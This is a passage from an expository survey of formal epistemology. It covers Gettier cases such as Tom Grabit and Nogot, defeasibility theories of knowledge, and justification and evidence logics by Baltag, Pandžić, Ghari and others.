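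After we add the mother's statement, only world 2 is compatible with both it and his assumption that she is truthful. This gives him new combined evidence that the twin is guilty, which is inconsistent with what he saw, so he stops believing that Tom did it. But the new combined evidence is false, which makes the mother's statement misleading. He would lose his belief if he heard the statement, but it does not stop him from knowing now that Tom did it.

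This result depends on the default assumption. If the professor had no view about whether Tom's mother was truthful, the only new combined evidence would be true, and her statement would not shake his belief. In the model, then, her statement shakes his belief only because he is willing to trust her. This agrees with Fett's answer to the suggestion that her words alone would defeat the justification.

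The model gives a different result for the Nogot case, as it should. The teacher's only evidence is that Nogot owns a Ford, which is true at worlds 1 and 2 of the Nogot table. This gives him a justification for believing that someone in the class owns one, but the justification is false at world 4. The truth that Nogot owns no Ford holds at none of the worlds where his evidence is true, so it produces no false combined evidence and defeats his belief without being misleading.

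The professor's false belief about his birthplace also becomes harmless. His evidence about Tom is true and consistent with his evidence about where he was born. The "or" statement is misleading because, combined with his mistake about his birthplace, it implies that Tom is innocent.

### How much work the defeaters do

Baltag and colleagues prove that someone knows P, in their sense, exactly when she has an argument for P that is consistent with every proposition that is not misleading. This condition resembles the indefeasibility condition with Klein's exception, but it amounts to requiring a true argument that fits the rest of the person's evidence. This is because the complete description of the actual world is never misleading, and an argument is consistent with that description only if the argument is true.

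This brings the theory close to Michael Clark's proposal that knowledge must not rest on false grounds. Baltag and colleagues consider their condition stronger, because Clark looks only at the grounds a person uses, while they also require those grounds to fit the rest of her evidence. If the professor had a trustworthy but mistaken note placing Tom in another city that afternoon, the professor would satisfy Clark's rule but would have no justification in their sense. Their condition is weaker than the original defeasibility theory, however, because it does not let misleading truths defeat a justification.

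Their definition of "misleading" also differs from Klein's, as we can see by reading one of their examples as a version of the Nogot story. Suppose the teacher has evidence that only Nogot owns a Ford, and separate evidence that Havit does not own one. In fact only Havit does. Under their definition, the truth that Nogot owns no Ford is misleading, because together with the false evidence about Havit it implies that nobody in the class owns one. On Klein's account it would still be a genuine defeater, because it directly contradicts the teacher's reason.

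In this example the teacher's belief survives every truth that is not misleading, but his justification does not. If he learned the whole truth, he would still believe that someone owns a Ford, but now because of Havit. Baltag and colleagues conclude that knowledge requires a single argument that remains good throughout, not just a stable belief. They connect this requirement with Lehrer's "ultra-justification game", in which a believer defends a claim against a critic who knows everything and may correct her with any truth.

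Their condition correctly denies that the teacher knows, but only because his argument is false. It is less useful when the argument is true and the problem is how the person came by it. Suppose Tom took the book while a real twin was standing in the next aisle. If we represent what the professor saw as evidence that *Tom* took the book, the professor knows, because this is true. If we represent it as evidence that someone who *looked like* Tom took the book, and add the professor's default assumption that nobody else looks like Tom, he does not know, because the assumption is false. In the original story, where Tom has no twin, the professor knows either way.

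The second representation seems better because it explains why a real twin matters and an imaginary one does not, but the framework does not require us to use it. Whether Dr Lamb knows that her student Linus owns a Lamborghini depends on the same choice. Her evidence is true if we represent it as the claim that Linus owns the car, but false if we represent it as the claim that he is behaving honestly.

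The default assumptions cause another difficulty. Someone who assumes for no reason that a tossed coin will land tails has, in this framework, a piece of evidence that it will. If the coin lands tails and she has no evidence to the contrary, she counts as having known it would. Baltag and colleagues say that "evidence" is mainly a technical term for them, so they could exclude such assumptions. They would then need a standard for admitting assumptions, and the professor's assumption that Tom has no double would have to meet it.

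### Combining terms with rankings

Evidence models, unlike justification terms, do not record inferences. An agent who believes something in such a model also believes everything that follows from it, on the same evidence. Several logicians have therefore tried to combine justification terms with a mechanism for defeat.

Alexandru Baltag, Bryan Renne and Sonja Smets built such a model in *The Logic of Justified Belief Change, Soft Evidence and Defeasible Knowledge* (2012), an earlier companion to their work on conclusive evidence. The model ranks possible worlds by plausibility and has terms for the person's evidence. Its operations include introducing new evidence, drawing an inference from evidence, and accepting evidence either irrevocably or strongly. Irrevocable acceptance removes the worlds that conflict with the evidence, while strong acceptance only ranks them below the others, so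 later evidence can still bring them back.

The difference between irrevocable and strong acceptance matters when the new evidence could be wrong. If the professor irrevocably accepted that a twin took the book, and this was false, he could never recover the truth, but he could after a strong acceptance. Egré and colleagues note that work in this framework analyses both Lehrer's and Gettier's examples.

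With both terms and a ranking, we may also be able to solve the problem of the teacher's hunch. We can test whether both his conclusion and the claims his evidence depends on would survive every truth. "Someone in the class owns a Ford" passes because of the hunch, but "Nogot owns a Ford" fails, so the teacher does not count as knowing if both must pass. This requirement does not solve the professor's case, because Mrs. Grabit's statement is still a defeater under the ranking.

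### Default reasons

Stipe Pandžić's default justification logic builds defeat into the justification terms. It uses John Pollock's distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters, which *Reasoning about knowledge using defeasible logic* explains with the colour of an object. If an object looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think it is not red. An undercutting defeater only weakens the connection between looking red and being red. Learning that red lights are shining on the object does this without giving a reason to think it is not red, since red things also look red under red light.

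Pandžić's key rule allows a tentative inference. Let w be the teacher's evidence for W, that Nogot drives a Ford and has the papers for it. Let N be "Nogot owns a Ford", and let u be a reason to accept that if W, then N. The rule is:

> Given w:W, conclude (u·w):N, provided that (u·w):N is consistent with what we have accepted.

Suppose the teacher now learns that the car comes from a rental company. This supports an undercutting conclusion:

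> ¬[u:(W→N)]

So u no longer supports the step from driving the car to owning it, and u·w no longer supports N. The teacher had also inferred that someone in the class owns a Ford, for the reason a·(u·w), where a justifies the step from N to that conclusion. Because this reason contains u·w, it fails too. The rental contract can therefore undermine a true conclusion without being evidence against it, which was impossible with either version of the sum axiom.

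Undercutting reasons can themselves be undercut. Mrs. Grabit's story undercuts the professor's step from "it looked like Tom" to "it was Tom". The fact that she is a compulsive liar undercuts the step from her story to "Tom has a twin". Given both facts, the professor's original reason supports his conclusion again.

The terms also help distinguish restoring a justification from creating a new one. When we add all the relevant truths, the professor regains his original term. The teacher can again justify believing that someone in the class owns a Ford, but only with a different term, for the evidence about Havit. If we require the person's original term to justify the belief once we add all the relevant truths, only the professor knows, and we need no separate definition of a restorer.

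Pandžić designed the logic as a theory of argument, and its standard example is Pollock's red light rather than a Gettier case. Whoever applies it to knowledge has to supply the default rules, because the logic determines only what follows from them. In the Lucky Lamb case, one modeler might let Linus's lie undercut the inference from his behaviour to his owning the car, while another might let the fact that he inherited the car cancel that undercutter.

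*Reasoning about knowledge using defeasible logic* itself uses "defeasible knowledge" in a different sense. A proposition counts as knowledge once an inquiry has proved it to the appropriate standard, and it can lose that status when new evidence turns up. Knowledge in this sense does not have to be true. In an inquiry into Nogot's car, the proposition that he owned a Ford could count as knowledge and later lose that status. Under the indefeasibility condition, by contrast, the rental contract prevents anyone from knowing that he owned a Ford, even if nobody ever finds the contract.

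### Counterfactuals and justification terms

Standard justification logic has no counterfactuals, so Artemov's translation of the indefeasibility condition left out the words "had she known it". Ghari (2025), in *Justification logics with counterfactual and relevant conditionals*, adds a symbol that can express them. The formula F > G means "if F were true, G would be true". It holds at a world if G is true at all the most similar worlds where F is true. The application axiom becomes:

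> (s:(F > G) ∧ t:F) > (s·t):G

Ghari uses the language to state Robert Nozick's 1981 definition of knowledge. A person knows F by method t when F is true, she believes F by t, and two counterfactuals hold:

> ¬F > ¬(t:F)  
> F > t:F

The first means that she would not believe F by that method if F were false, and the second means that she would believe it by that method if F were true.

Ghari applies this definition to Gettier's second case. If the statement "Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona" were false, Brown would be somewhere else, such as Boston. Smith would have the same evidence about Jones and would still believe the statement. The first counterfactual is therefore false, so Smith does not know that the statement is true.

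The reasoning is sound, but the formal model does little to support it. No world in the model is compatible with any of Smith's reasons, so every term supports every formula, including the claim that Jones owns no Ford, and Smith's evidence plays no distinctive role. The derivation also has a small gap. Ghari gives Smith a reason c for the ordinary conditional "if Jones owns a Ford, then Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona", but the application axiom needs a reason for the counterfactual version. Letting c justify the counterfactual version instead closes the gap.

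Ghari also discusses Chisholm's sheep in the field, in the version where the visible animal is a dog in disguise. In Ghari's model, the observer meets all of Nozick's conditions for knowing that there is a sheep, although she does not have infallible knowledge. The model includes a world with no sheep in which she does not believe there is one. In the story, however, removing the hidden sheep would leave the disguised dog where it was, and she would still be fooled. So the first counterfactual, that she would not believe there was a sheep if there were none, should be false. Nozick's definition then gives the right answer, that she does not know there is a sheep.

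Ghari takes a better counterexample to Nozick from Colin McGinn. In a country where people habitually pretend to be in pain, a visitor believes all of them, including the one man who really is in pain. He would not behave as if he were in pain if he weren't, so her belief about him meets Nozick's conditions, but she is right only by luck.

The same language can express defeat by a truth q. If r is a reason through which the person might learn q, then q defeats her reason t for F when q is true and

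> r:q > ¬(t:F)

This formula translates "had she known it" literally, and Feldman's radio case is again a counterexample. In the most similar worlds where Smith learns about the song, his radio is on, so the formula wrongly counts the song as a defeater.

Adding the new reason to the old one with sum does not avoid this, because Ghari keeps the sum axioms in counterfactual form, t:F > (t+r):F, and in this logic a counterfactual implies the corresponding ordinary conditional. So adding a reason this way can never defeat a justification. In this language, we can represent the loss of a justification only by moving to another world, where more than the person's information may have changed.

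### What models without terms show

Some results about Gettier cases need neither justification terms nor defeaters. In *Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic* (2013), Timothy Williamson describes models in which someone judges a quantity by how it appears. Suppose a thermometer reads 20 degrees, and its reader can know the temperature only to within 2 degrees even if the reading is exactly right. Williamson adds that any error in the reading widens this margin. If the thermometer is off by 1 degree, she can know the temperature only to within 3 degrees.

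She cannot tell whether the thermometer is off, so she is justified in believing what she would know if it were right, namely that the temperature is between 18 and 22 degrees. Suppose the actual temperature is 21. Her belief is then true and justified, but it is not knowledge, because she knows only that the temperature is between 17 and 23.

This case depends on the rule that errors widen the range, which a defender of the JTB definition can reject. The rule is still plausible, since an instrument that is off by one degree might easily have been off by a little more. The case does not involve a false premise or a second piece of luck that makes up for the first.

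Stalnaker's condition gives the opposite answer. Suppose the reader ranks all temperatures from 18 to 22 equally at the top. The actual world is then among her most plausible worlds, and learning a truth never rules it out, so her belief survives every truth and counts as knowledge. The condition implies that anyone without false beliefs knows everything she believes. This includes Dr Lamb in the version where all her beliefs are true, so we cannot use a ranking to explain what is wrong with her belief either.

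In *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief* (2009), Joseph Halpern, Dov Samet and Ella Segev ask more generally whether we can define knowledge using only belief and the ordinary logical connectives. They assume that people believe whatever they know, and that people who believe something know that they believe it. An explicit definition would be a formula about belief that the axioms prove equivalent to "she knows p". They prove that no such formula exists if knowledge obeys S5, the strongest of the usual logics of knowledge, or any weaker set of axioms.

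The reason differs between strong and weak logics. In S5, a person's beliefs determine her knowledge, because she knows p exactly when p is true at every world where she has the same beliefs, but no formula about belief expresses this. In weaker logics, her beliefs do not even determine what she knows. Suppose we swap the two lowest worlds in the teacher's ranking, "neither owns one" and "only Havit owns one". His beliefs stay the same, since they depend only on the top world, but now he knows that someone in the class owns a Ford. To describe the difference, we have to mention what he would believe if he learned something new.

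Halpern, Samet and Segev also show that plain true belief satisfies every axiom of S4.4, a logic slightly weaker than S5, and therefore every axiom of S4.2 and S4.3. Someone could use "knows" to mean "truly believes" without violating any of these axioms, even when talking about Smith's ten coins. Gettier's verdict that Smith doesn't know therefore has to come from the models or from further axioms.

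Adding justification as a separate operator does not remove the difficulty for S5, because S5 knowledge provably does not reduce to belief and justification together if no axiom connects the two. This condition is a substantial restriction, since in the evidence models of Baltag and colleagues, believing something consists in having a justification for it.
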